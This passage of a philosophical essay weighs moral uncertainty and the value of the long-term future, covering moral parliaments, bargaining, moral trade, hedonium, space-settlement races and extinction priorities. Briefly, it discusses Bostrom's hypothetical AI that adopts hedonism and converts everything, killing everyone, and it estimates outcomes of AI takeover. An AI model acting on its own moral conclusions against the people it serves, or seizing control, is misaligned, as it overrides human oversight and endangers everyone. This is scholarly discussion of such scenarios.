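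This reply works well for what the total view implies about extinction. It is weaker for hedonium, which needs several further assumptions. Suppose a person has 10% credence in the total view, 20% in hedonism given the total view, and 5% in hedonium being at least a thousand times as efficient as happy minds. Their credence in all three together is 0.1%. They may also have 2% credence in a total objective-list view on which hedonium is nearly worthless, and that view also has cosmic stakes. Since both views are linear, the size of the universe alone doesn't make the less likely one outweigh the other.

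Greaves and Ord identify another result that many readers will reject. For any population of very happy people, expected choiceworthiness favours some much larger population whose members' lives are only just above the decision-maker's effective critical level. This follows from any nonzero credence in critical-level views, which include the total view. Greaves and Ord think this result may justify changing how the method handles extremely small probabilities, but not abandoning the method.

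Ignoring any theory below some credence, say 0.1%, would still make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose hedonism has 2% credence, and a philosopher divides that equally among a hundred versions that differ slightly in how they measure pleasure. Each version then has 0.02% and hedonism is ignored, although all the versions favour a universe full of bliss.

### A parliament of theories

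Bostrom and Ord proposed a different model, the moral parliament. Each theory sends delegates to an imagined parliament in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. Nobody has to compare units of value between theories, since a delegate who says the stakes are a trillion times as high still has one vote.

If a simple majority decided everything, a theory with 51% of the votes would always win. One remedy is to have the delegates expect a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives them a reason to trade.

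Suppose there are 90 liberals and 10 hedonists, and two questions to settle: how people live in the solar system, and what happens in distant galaxies. For the liberals, getting their way on the first is worth 1 and on the second 0.01. For the hedonists, the second is worth 1 and the first 0.0001. Without a trade, the hedonists have a 10% chance of getting their way on each question. They could give up their chance on the first in return for certainty on the second. The liberals would then gain 0.1 and lose 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while the hedonists would gain 0.9 and lose almost nothing. Both sides benefit because each is nearly indifferent about one of the questions, and we can show this without assuming a shared unit for comparing their values.

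A minority can therefore have great influence over the questions that matter most to it. In this example, one hedonist among a hundred delegates could obtain the distant galaxies, because the liberals would gain 0.01 on the first question and lose only 0.0099 on the second. A theory with a credence of one in a million could get only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining them. However large its own stakes are, its influence depends on what the other delegates are willing to trade. If the liberals did not care about distant galaxies at all, a single hedonist could get them in exchange for any small favour.

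The outcome would change if other delegates also had strong opinions about the galaxies. Delegates for a strict asymmetric view might prefer the galaxies to stay empty, and they too would give up everything in the solar system to get their way. The two minorities would have to bid against each other or compromise, and the number of delegates each had would matter again.

The delegates could also trade across different ways the universe might be, and such trades could leave scope-sensitive views with almost no influence. Suppose that, before learning any astronomy, the parliament thinks the affectable universe is equally likely to contain 10²² or 10⁴⁰ stars. Linear delegates would give up all their votes in the smaller universe for a few extra votes in the larger one. Delegates for bounded views would accept, because both universes are more than big enough for them. If the universe turns out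 to be the smaller one, the linear delegates will have no votes.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) recalls suggesting that a total utilitarian might have reason to act as if they had made such a deal, but adds that the utilitarian may not accept the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar idea in a note to the Forethought essay, as a way to resist their claim that more is at stake on the linear view. But nobody made the deal. A person who first considers moral uncertainty after learning the size of the universe has no promise to keep, and it is unclear why an imaginary promise should bind them.

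### Bargaining without votes

Formal bargaining theory offers a more exact way to avoid the problem of units. John Nash's solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying one party's values by a million multiplies every product by a million, so the choice stays the same. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash's solution as a "collective" normalisation, meaning that the scale for each theory depends on which other theories are taking part.

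In the three-view example, the choice of fallback matters a great deal. If the fallback is extinction, the safe option is a gain on every view, but the upside option is an enormous loss on the ceiling-only view. That loss rules out the upside option, however little credence the person has in that view. Huge stakes no longer make a low-credence view dominate, but any option that it ranks below the fallback is ruled out.

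Suppose instead that a view chosen at random decides if the bargaining fails. The upside option is best on the linear view and the safe option is best on the other two, so the upside option has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Lowering that chance would be worse on the linear view and raising it would be worse on the others, so no bargain between these two options improves on the fallback on all three views. Each view's influence stays in proportion to its credence, which is fair in one sense, but on the ceiling-only view this leaves a one-in-thirty chance of the worst feasible future.

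*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also notes that methods of this general kind are vulnerable to lying unless one theory alone determines the result. Within one person, the lying might be self-deception. Someone who wanted hedonism to win could convince themselves that hedonists would accept nothing less than the best future, which would shift the bargain in hedonism's favour.

### Scope sensitivity as part of a person's values

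These methods treat each moral view as a theory that may be true or false. A person may instead think that they care about several things, one of which is the total amount of happiness. Wei Dai's phrase "the total utilitarian in me" fits this view. The weight of scope sensitivity then reflects how much the person cares about scale compared with freedom, fairness or their own family, rather than the probability that total utilitarianism is correct.

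This makes the problem of units easier, because the person can examine their own tradeoffs. They might ask how many extra happy lives in another galaxy would justify a serious loss of freedom on Earth. Their answers will be vague, but they concern a single set of values.

Giving a linear view little weight does not by itself prevent it from dominating, because any positive weight is enough when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a person's overall value is the sum of an ordinary part, which can never exceed 1, and a part that is linear in the amount of happiness, on which common-sense utopia is worth one millionth. On the linear part, a future with 10²² times as much happiness as the utopia is worth 10¹⁶. A 1-in-10¹⁵ chance of that future is therefore worth 10, which is more than the ordinary part can ever contribute.

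The person can avoid this by capping the linear part at, say, 0.1. No amount of hedonium would then make up for losing common-sense utopia. But their values as a whole would have a ceiling, which brings the difficulties of bounded views. Alternatively, they can divide their efforts instead of adding up values, for example by giving a tenth of their donations to projects a total utilitarian would choose. This limits how much effort goes to the scope-sensitive part, but it doesn't help when a single decision, such as whether to risk extinction for a chance of hedonium, affects everything the person cares about.

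*Beyond Astronomical Waste* takes the linear part's reasoning further. If our universe is a simulation inside a much larger one, our descendants might find a way to influence the larger universe, where far more would be at stake than in all the galaxies we could reach. Someone who lets the linear part set their priorities because there are so many stars has a similar reason to let this possibility take priority over the stars. Wei Dai is unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging and does not recommend acting on it directly. The essay recommends improving humanity's ability to answer philosophical questions, so that later generations can work out whether such possibilities deserve any weight.

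## Whether convergence or trade can recover the lost value

Even if few possible futures are mostly great on a fussy view, a civilisation could still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought considers two ways this might happen. People might come to agree on what is best and pursue it together, or they might keep disagreeing but trade so that each side gets most of what it wants.

Because of these possibilities, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. He used to think it was less than 1%.

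### What convergence would take

Forethought's term "WAM-convergence" stands for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Most people with power would have to arrive at the right moral view, care enough to act on it, and care about goodness as such. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else mattered far more is doing good, but would not switch to pursuing the best future. If convergence were strong enough, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a dictator would work out what was valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed that convergence would be this strong.

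People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, which is one reason for optimism. Many of their remaining disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the agreement may fade once everyone is healthy and rich.

Some of the agreement exists only because people face penalties for dissent. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the church had until then defended. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their change of mind may be sincere, but it began with pressure, which can push people towards false views as easily as true ones.

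The decline of slavery and the spread of democracy look like better evidence because they suggest that moral views improve over time, but people who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Forethought adds that a total utilitarian might see a more mixed record, because birth rates have fallen and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, has arisen. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, as they did until the late 19th century, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

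Past reforms also happened partly because enslaved people, workers and women protested, went on strike and argued their case. Future reforms may lack this pressure. Chickens can't do any of these things, nor can people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. Engineers might even design digital minds that never complain.

### Better advice and greater wealth

Advanced AI could give everyone an adviser that reasons about ethics better than any philosopher. This would correct many factual and logical errors, but people who start from different intuitions could still reach different conclusions without making any. People might also ignore the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and few people would give the money for their partner's birthday present to strangers because an idealised version of themselves had concluded they should.

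Wealth might also help, because even a weak concern for others could lead a very rich civilisation to spend most of its resources on making the world better. Suppose that someone gets ln *s* units of satisfaction from spending *s* dollars on themselves, and *a*/1,000 from spending *a* dollars on making the world better. Another dollar spent on themselves is worth about 1/*s*, while another dollar spent on the world is always worth 1/1,000, so they will spend the first $1,000 on themselves and everything after that on the world. If they have $1,000 they will give nothing, but if they have $1 million they will give 99.9% of it.

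Present behaviour gives little support to this model. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish desires also may not level off. Some people might want twice as many years of bliss, twice as many copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rivals own. And those who spend their wealth on a cause may choose the wrong one.

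### Whether moral realism would help

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, careful enquirers might all find the same moral truths, as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. Forethought agrees that realism makes convergence more likely, but points out that the truth might be very far from what people want. For instance, hedonism might be true and require everyone to be replaced by hedonium.

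Whether people would act on such a truth depends partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people who suspect the truth is unwelcome have a reason not to look for it, just as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and not mind doing it, in which case everyone might accept the right view without changing how they act.

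One kind of moral realism offers more hope of convergence. It holds that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that people who have those experiences can perceive it directly. Anyone who felt the best kind of bliss would then tend to recognise its value. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds so unlike ours that no human could have them without ceasing to be human.

If moral realism is false, the obvious alternative is that what is best for each person depends on what they would want after ideal reflection. People would then have no unwelcome moral truth to resist, but little would make their views converge. To converge, they would have to agree on how to trade different goods against each other, how far to trust their first intuitions and even what counts as ideal reflection.

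Forethought thinks it unlikely that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, though many people expect this. If a mostly-great future is a very narrow target, shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same point, whereas strong arguments or the felt quality of experience might persuade any intelligent being. This reasoning is persuasive for fussy views, but on an easygoing view rough agreement would be enough, and shared human nature could well produce it.

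### How moral trade works

People who never agree about morality may still help one another. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mostly about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about much more.

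Even people with opposing goals can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Both can gain even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then expect the original two donations to have the same net effect as an unopposed $500 donation to her cause. She gains from the deal if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar for her cause.

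Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Deposits that people forfeit for cheating could help with the first problem. Forethought suggests future technology might allow unbreakable contracts, but no contract can show what someone would have done without it. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, since a person might take up eating meat hoping someone will pay them to stop.

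### Bostrom's Milky Way reserve

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes a similar compromise for the whole accessible universe. Suppose an AI discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and sets out to do what is morally right. It might convert everything into hedonium, killing everyone. Bostrom would be inclined to set aside a reserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. The other hundred billion galaxies would become hedonium, so a hedonist would lose only about a hundred-billionth of the possible value.

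The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that someone who chose the reserve could claim to place great weight on morality. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant to it, just as we don't excuse a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Within the Milky Way, choosing the reserve might mean 10²⁴ happy beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the hedonist's standards, this would be far worse than all other wrongs in history combined. Häggström also prefers the reserve, but he doesn't share Bostrom's justification for it.

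The objection is a good one if a convinced hedonist has complete control and chooses the reserve anyway. It is much weaker if the reserve is part of a bargain, because the hedonist then has to compare it with what would happen if negotiations failed. If refusing carried even a one-in-a-billion risk that there would be no hedonium anywhere, the expected loss would be a hundred times the loss from giving up the Milky Way.

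Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, study a general version of the proposal, in which people preserve Earth and its surroundings and optimise everything else. They leave open where the boundary should lie and what to maximise beyond it. They find the case for this compromise strong, mainly because a region that seems enormous to people on Earth is a negligible part of the cosmos, but they do not consider it definitive.

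### A trade between near and far

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) explains why such a bargain might suit most people. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying parties, concern life near Earth in the fairly near future, and a modest amount of resources can satisfy them. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are scope-sensitive and give the same weight to every place and time. People therefore mostly want nearby resources for their mundane values, but can accept distant galaxies for their exotic ones. Many people hold both kinds of values.

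In Nardo's example, *x* is the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side and *y* is its share of distant resources. The two sides' utilities are

- mundane: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*),
- exotic: *x* + 100*y*.

| Division | Mundane | Exotic |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets everything nearby, exotic side everything distant | 100 | 100 |
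| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

If the two sides start from an equal split of both goods, each gives up its half of the good it values at 1 and receives the other half of the good it values at 100, so both gain 49.5. Nash's bargaining solution selects this trade.

An equal split is generous to the exotic side, since few people today want to maximise anything across billions of galaxies. Suppose this side starts with only 1% of each kind of resource. Before trade, its utility is 1.01 and the mundane side's is 99.99. Nash's solution gives the exotic side about 51% of the distant resources. If it starts with 0.1%, it ends up with about 5%. Trade multiplies a small minority's share of the distant galaxies roughly fiftyfold. If each side cared a million times as much about its own kind of resource as about the other, instead of a hundred times, one person in a million could obtain about half of the distant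 galaxies.

Nardo gives such an outcome a probability of about 5%, the product of four rough estimates: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that both kinds of value have comparable influence, a 45% chance that the two sides still want different things by then, and a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts.

The third estimate reflects the worry that mundane values may not stay mundane. People who compete for status might want galaxies because their neighbours have them. Others might start to care about simulated minds after getting to know some. But a religious commitment to Jerusalem or the Ganges can't turn into a desire for distant stars, and Nardo reports that learning the universe is ten times larger doesn't affect the part of a person that enjoys parties.

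Dividing the universe by time would be less attractive than dividing it by distance. If the mundane side had everything for a million years and then handed it over, the other side would eventually turn the mundane side's descendants into hedonium.

### When both sides want the same galaxies

The parties in Nardo's example gain from trade because they want different things. Two linear views that give equal weight to every region have no similar trade to make. If a hedonist and an objective-list theorist each own half of the universe and think the other's half worthless, each gets half of the possible value by their own view, and swapping galaxies won't increase either share.

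They could still do better by creating something that both value. Forethought suggests a society whose members are blissful and wise. If each side thinks it 80% as good as its own ideal, both get 0.8 instead of 0.5. But each view's best use of resources may be very specific, in which case a mixture could be nearly worthless to both. Similar views may be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

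Much therefore depends on how many people with linear views hold the right one. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would then make up 1% of those competing for distant galaxies. If the competitors get equal shares, altruists would control only 1% of those galaxies, and altruists with the right view would control less than that unless all altruists shared it.

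### The case against hedonists

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* disputes the assumption, behind proposals to give distant galaxies to hedonists, that everyone else would lose little. Today, the only way to create more pleasure is to improve the lives of beings who feel it, or to create more such beings. With better technology, someone could simulate on a loop the moment a marriage proposal is accepted, without the relationship that led up to it. If the most efficient pleasure turned out to be that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar, a strict hedonist would have to fill the universe with that experience.

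Even friendship might require too much computation. Among 100 people who all interact, there are 4,950 pairs, and each person's mind has to represent many others. Simulating 100 contented castaways who know only trees and rocks could take much less computation. A hedonist might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires something like a human life. The essay answers that this makes the value of the future depend on an uncertain fact about minds. Anyone who would still reject the butterflies if pleasure didn't require such a life already cares about more than pleasure.

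This is a powerful argument against hedonism for people who share the reaction to the butterflies, but some hedonists don't share it. One commenter who leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism expects the best experiences to be rich ones in large, interconnected minds. This commenter would think for a long time before creating any hedonium, and would not impose a future that other people concerned with the long term rejected. Another commenter concluded that hedonists may be much less worrying than hedonism.

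The argument is also stronger against giving hedonists complete control than against trading with them. Filling a distant galaxy with looping proposals takes almost nothing from someone with mundane values. But someone who wants as many full lives as possible loses a galaxy that could have held them, and so has strong reason to bid for it.

### Views that object at any distance

Some people would object to hedonium however far away it was. Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes have value even on lifeless worlds, so people should leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is. They are sceptical of this view because a living Earth seems so much better than a dead planet. But for anyone who accepts it, almost every galaxy that a hedonist optimises is a loss, and keeping the Milky Way intact makes up for little of that loss.

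Readers of *Stratified Utopia* raised a similar problem about Earth. One person may see nature as horrible and full of suffering, while another would find life in a fully AI-managed environment torture. Nardo replied that people this troubled by wild animal suffering are usually scope-sensitive, so they should care far more about what happens elsewhere. Nardo had no good answer for someone who cares only about whether there is any suffering on Earth, or for two religions that claim the same holy site.

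How serious this is depends on what people object to. A hedonist gives up little by promising that there will be no suffering in the distant galaxies, and that promise may satisfy someone whose only concern is suffering. The hedonist has much less to offer someone who objects to any change at all. If such people are in the majority and decide by vote, they may ban what the hedonist wants.

### Threats

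Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he complies, he has less to devote to what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would prefer that they had never met. People with the right moral view may be especially easy to exploit if they are unwilling to make threats of their own.

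Forethought has not studied the problem in depth, and notes that researchers hesitate to publish on it because the ideas might encourage threats. It does identify which moral views are most at risk. The table shows, for each view, whether trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future if that view were correct.

| Correct view | Nobody carries out threats | Threats use a small but significant share of resources |
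|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bads subtracted from goods | Likely | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily |
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other views want compatible things | Less likely still, especially if bads weigh heavily |

Views that count goods and bads separately are the most vulnerable to threats, because they imply that even a small amount of bads can ruin a large future. A legal system might prevent threats, but those who expect to profit from extortion have a reason to oppose such a system.

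### Who takes part in the bargain

Trade can help the right view only if someone who holds it has something to trade, so the view's expected share of distant resources depends on how power is divided. Suppose that one person in a thousand holds the right view, that it is exotic in Nardo's sense, and that everyone else has mundane values. A dictator chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of holding the right view, so its expected share would be 0.1%. With ten equally powerful rulers, there is about a 1% chance that one of them holds it and could trade for all the distant resources, so the expected share rises to about 1%. If power is spread across a large population, the people who hold the right view end up with about 5%.

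If nobody holds the right view, trade makes the future better only by the standards of other views. Ord thinks trade would probably still do more good than harm, because people's moral views are likely to cluster around the truth. That is reasonable for Victoria and Paul, but it is less reassuring about the distant future if value is fragile, because being close to the truth may then not be enough.

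People pursuing their own interests might reach a great future, much as the world became rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it. But people who might have been created can't pay for their own existence, and buyers may want digital servants whose lives are bad. Something valuable in itself, such as knowledge, may also be useful for other purposes, but people who want it only for its uses will probably produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake. In Forethought's comparison, someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more of them than someone who wants to be well read.

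### Competition for the stars

A group with good values also needs to reach distant galaxies before its rivals do. In 2012, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling space at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to create rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem likely to take nearly everything, since they devote no resources to welfare.

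Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up with the other civilisation by also spending nothing on welfare until the expansion was over. Their probes would only have to carry instructions about what to do afterwards, which might take up a billionth of the probes' data storage and slow them by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. The two civilisations would then divide the universe almost evenly, which for the Eudaimonians could be half as good as having all of it.

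The argument makes several assumptions:

- The probes' goals do not change as they copy themselves, which error-correcting codes might ensure.
- The Eudaimonians are patient enough to put off what they want for billions of years.
- Settlers can defend the stars they already hold.
- The reachable universe is finite. Its expansion puts very distant galaxies out of reach, whereas in an endless universe even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals.

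The slower civilisation's share depends heavily on the difference in speed. Suppose the civilisations start ten light years apart, each star belongs to whoever arrives first, and we can ignore the expansion of space. The slower one then gets a sphere around its starting region. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, the sphere has a radius of about five trillion light years, far more than anyone could reach. If it is 1% slower, the radius is only about 500 light years, a small part of the Milky Way.

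Carlsmith gives a reason to worry about the larger difference in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Shulman's argument relies on what Carlsmith calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use. But Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and if the Eudaimonians did the same, they would destroy what they were competing for. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources only when this increased the number of worthwhile lives in the end, and to stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. Nobody knows enough about the physics of space travel to say whether they could keep pace within those limits.

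Rivals who want to use the galaxies could agree not to waste them, but Locusts have no reason to do so. Carlsmith also doubts the common claim that defence is easier than attack in space. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians might have to spend most of their resources on weapons. He thinks a world of Locusts could be terrible, but might still contain some value, since beings clever enough to build spaceships may be conscious.

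The most direct solution is to prevent anyone from creating Locusts, or to stop Locusts before they become powerful. Carlsmith believes the best futures probably require such restrictions, though the restrictions also frighten him. An authority strong enough to enforce them across many star systems could also ban hedonium, seize distant galaxies or exclude minority views from the bargain.

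## What follows for extinction, bad futures and improving the future

Keeping Locusts away from the stars could make the future safer but also, on some moral views, much less valuable. To weigh such effects against each other, MacAskill writes the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = chance of survival × value given survival.

Survival here means getting through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or any other near-total loss of value. The value given survival is the average value of the futures that could follow, as a share of the value of a best feasible future.

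Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the value given survival is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the risk would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

The table shows what humanity would gain by solving each problem completely.

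| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from certain survival | Gain from making every surviving future the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

These figures show how large each problem is, but not how much progress anyone could make on it. They also depend on a pessimistic estimate of the future's value given survival. If that value were 90%, as it might be on an easygoing view, guaranteeing survival would add 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08.

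MacAskill, drawing on Philip Trammell, notes that the two numbers may also be connected. A world that nearly destroys itself is probably bad at other things too. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are careful, face no risk and would achieve 13% of the best value. The other half are reckless, face a 40% risk and would achieve 5%. The averages are the same as in MacAskill's example, but removing the risk now adds only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01, half as much as before, because every world it saves is a reckless one.

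### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian regime that never ends. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Beyond Existential Risk* that the future can become much better or worse without one.

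In their example, small terrorist groups can make bioweapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5%. Someone following maxipok would form the world government. But if a future in which civilisation survives without that government is worth 1, forming it lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

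MacAskill and Assadi split a change like this into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value if we do. An action that moves these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes the expected value by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, they are 0.01 and −0.05.

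Maxipok would be a good guide if the second term were always negligible. The second term would be negligible if Dichotomy were true, that is, if futures clustered into very good and nearly worthless ones and no action could move a future out of these two groups. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, so one good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. An immortal dictator with complete control is a counterexample. The dictator could create anything from the worst society to the best, and might never learn which societies are better, or might not care.

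A ceiling on value could also produce Dichotomy, if nearly every surviving civilisation came close to it. But badness probably has no matching floor, as Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue. Suppose the solar system's resources support a huge population in excruciating pain, and someone has a technology that will either end this civilisation painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if the chance of expansion is below 10%. When badness keeps growing with scale, bad futures vary widely in value instead of clustering near zero, and making a terrible future less terrible may be among the best things anyone can do.

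The third reason is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times as good as the average of the other worthwhile uses we should expect. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that value probably has a heavy tail, but *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about this stronger claim. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may too. But even if that is true within each kind of experience, the kinds could still differ enormously in value. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

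MacAskill and Assadi also ask whether you would prefer ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. If the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as your own best, the three days would be better. The ten years seem at least as attractive, though perhaps only because nobody can imagine the best possible experience.

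Dichotomy fails if different groups divide the universe, even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other. If a group that makes the best use of resources controls 30% of the stars, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value. A treaty that raised the group's share to 31% would add another percentage point without preventing any catastrophe. This is the most convincing argument against Dichotomy because it works even on fussy views, though it assumes that no single group takes everything.

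### How fragility can support either side

If value is fragile and nearly all surviving civilisations miss what matters, saving a civilisation adds little expected value. This favours improving the values and institutions that will shape the future. But fragility can also divide futures into a few superb ones and a great many that are nearly worthless. Maxipok is the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone could then defend it by counting every flawed utopia as an existential catastrophe, though it would no longer give extinction special priority.

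Fragility can favour preventing extinction if a near miss is worth no more than a complete failure, because slightly improving a civilisation's values then achieves nothing, while avoiding extinction preserves a chance of success. But partial progress counts on the product model. With five independent factors, raising the average score on one of them from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value by a fifth, as much as removing a one-in-six risk of extinction.

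### Four outcomes on three moral views

Four outcomes show where the views differ on priorities. In the first, humanity dies out and nothing replaces it. In the second, AI with alien values takes over and fills the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. The third is an ordinary human future, assumed here to be common-sense utopia with 1% as much suffering as happiness. In the fourth, 1% of the affectable universe's resources go to producing pain as efficiently as possible, and the rest produce nothing of value.

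The suffering-focused view in the table counts only suffering, so its scale runs from 0 (no suffering) to −1 (the worst feasible future). The bounded view's minimum is as far below zero as its maximum is above it. The figures are illustrative, and the units differ between columns.

| Outcome | Hedonistic linear view | Bounded view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
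| Rule by AI with alien values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary human future | 0.0001 | 0.8 | −0.000001 |
| Vast suffering | −0.01 | −1 | −0.01 |

On the hedonistic view, the first three outcomes are nearly equal. Replacing certain extinction with a certain utopia is worth 0.0001, the same as lowering the chance of vast suffering by one percentage point or raising the chance of a best feasible future by 1 in 10,000.

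On the bounded view, going from extinction or alien AI to an ordinary human future adds 0.8 in value, and any further improvement adds at most 0.2. Survival under human control is therefore a much better goal than perfection, although avoiding vast suffering matters even more than survival if both are equally likely to be at stake. On the suffering-focused view, an ordinary human future is slightly worse than extinction, and almost all that matters is avoiding the fourth outcome.

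The zero for alien AI is the least certain figure. If its machinery contained minds that produced a thousandth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, the hedonist would value that future at about 0.001, ten times as much as common-sense utopia. If those minds suffered, the second outcome would become the fourth.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, users of the EA Forum spent a week debating whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures where we survive. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under this definition, an AI that killed everyone and built its own flourishing civilisation would not count as extinction, so most work against AI takeover counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

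*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), was a written discussion between five invited guests and other users. Much of their disagreement came from how they defined extinction. Moorhouse thought that the extinction of all intelligent life this century was much less than 1% likely. MacAskill put the risk of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave a figure of about 90%, because he expected AI to destroy the biosphere and doubted that it would be conscious. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AIs.

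Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, gave the most pessimistic estimate of the future's value if we survive. John expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only 0.0001% of all possible value, because our descendants would mostly use the stars for copies of themselves and for digital slaves. On that estimate, a one-percentage-point higher chance of making ideal use of 1% of the universe would be 100 times as good as turning certain extinction into certain survival.

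MacAskill asked how likely it was that many other people would come to share John's values. John answered with numbers he admitted were invented. He gave a 1-in-30 chance that hedonists of a certain kind would agree on what to build, and supposed that 1 in 20 influential people would become such hedonists. Together, these numbers give the hedonists an expected 600th of the universe. Survival is then worth about 17 times as much as the 1% improvement, so the priority reverses. An estimate as low as 0.0001% is hard to maintain, because even a small chance that things go well will dominate the average.

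John also gave Colbourn a model in which extinction is 90% likely and the best futures are 1,000 times as good as the default one. If the default future is worth 1, the expected value today is 0.1. Preventing extinction would raise it to 1, while ensuring that any surviving future is among the best would raise it to 100. John concluded that extinction work would have to be ten times as tractable to deserve priority, but on these figures it would have to be about 110 times as tractable. Colbourn replied that people who survive could still reach the best future later. He added that nobody has shown how to align a superintelligent AI, which he thought the best futures require.

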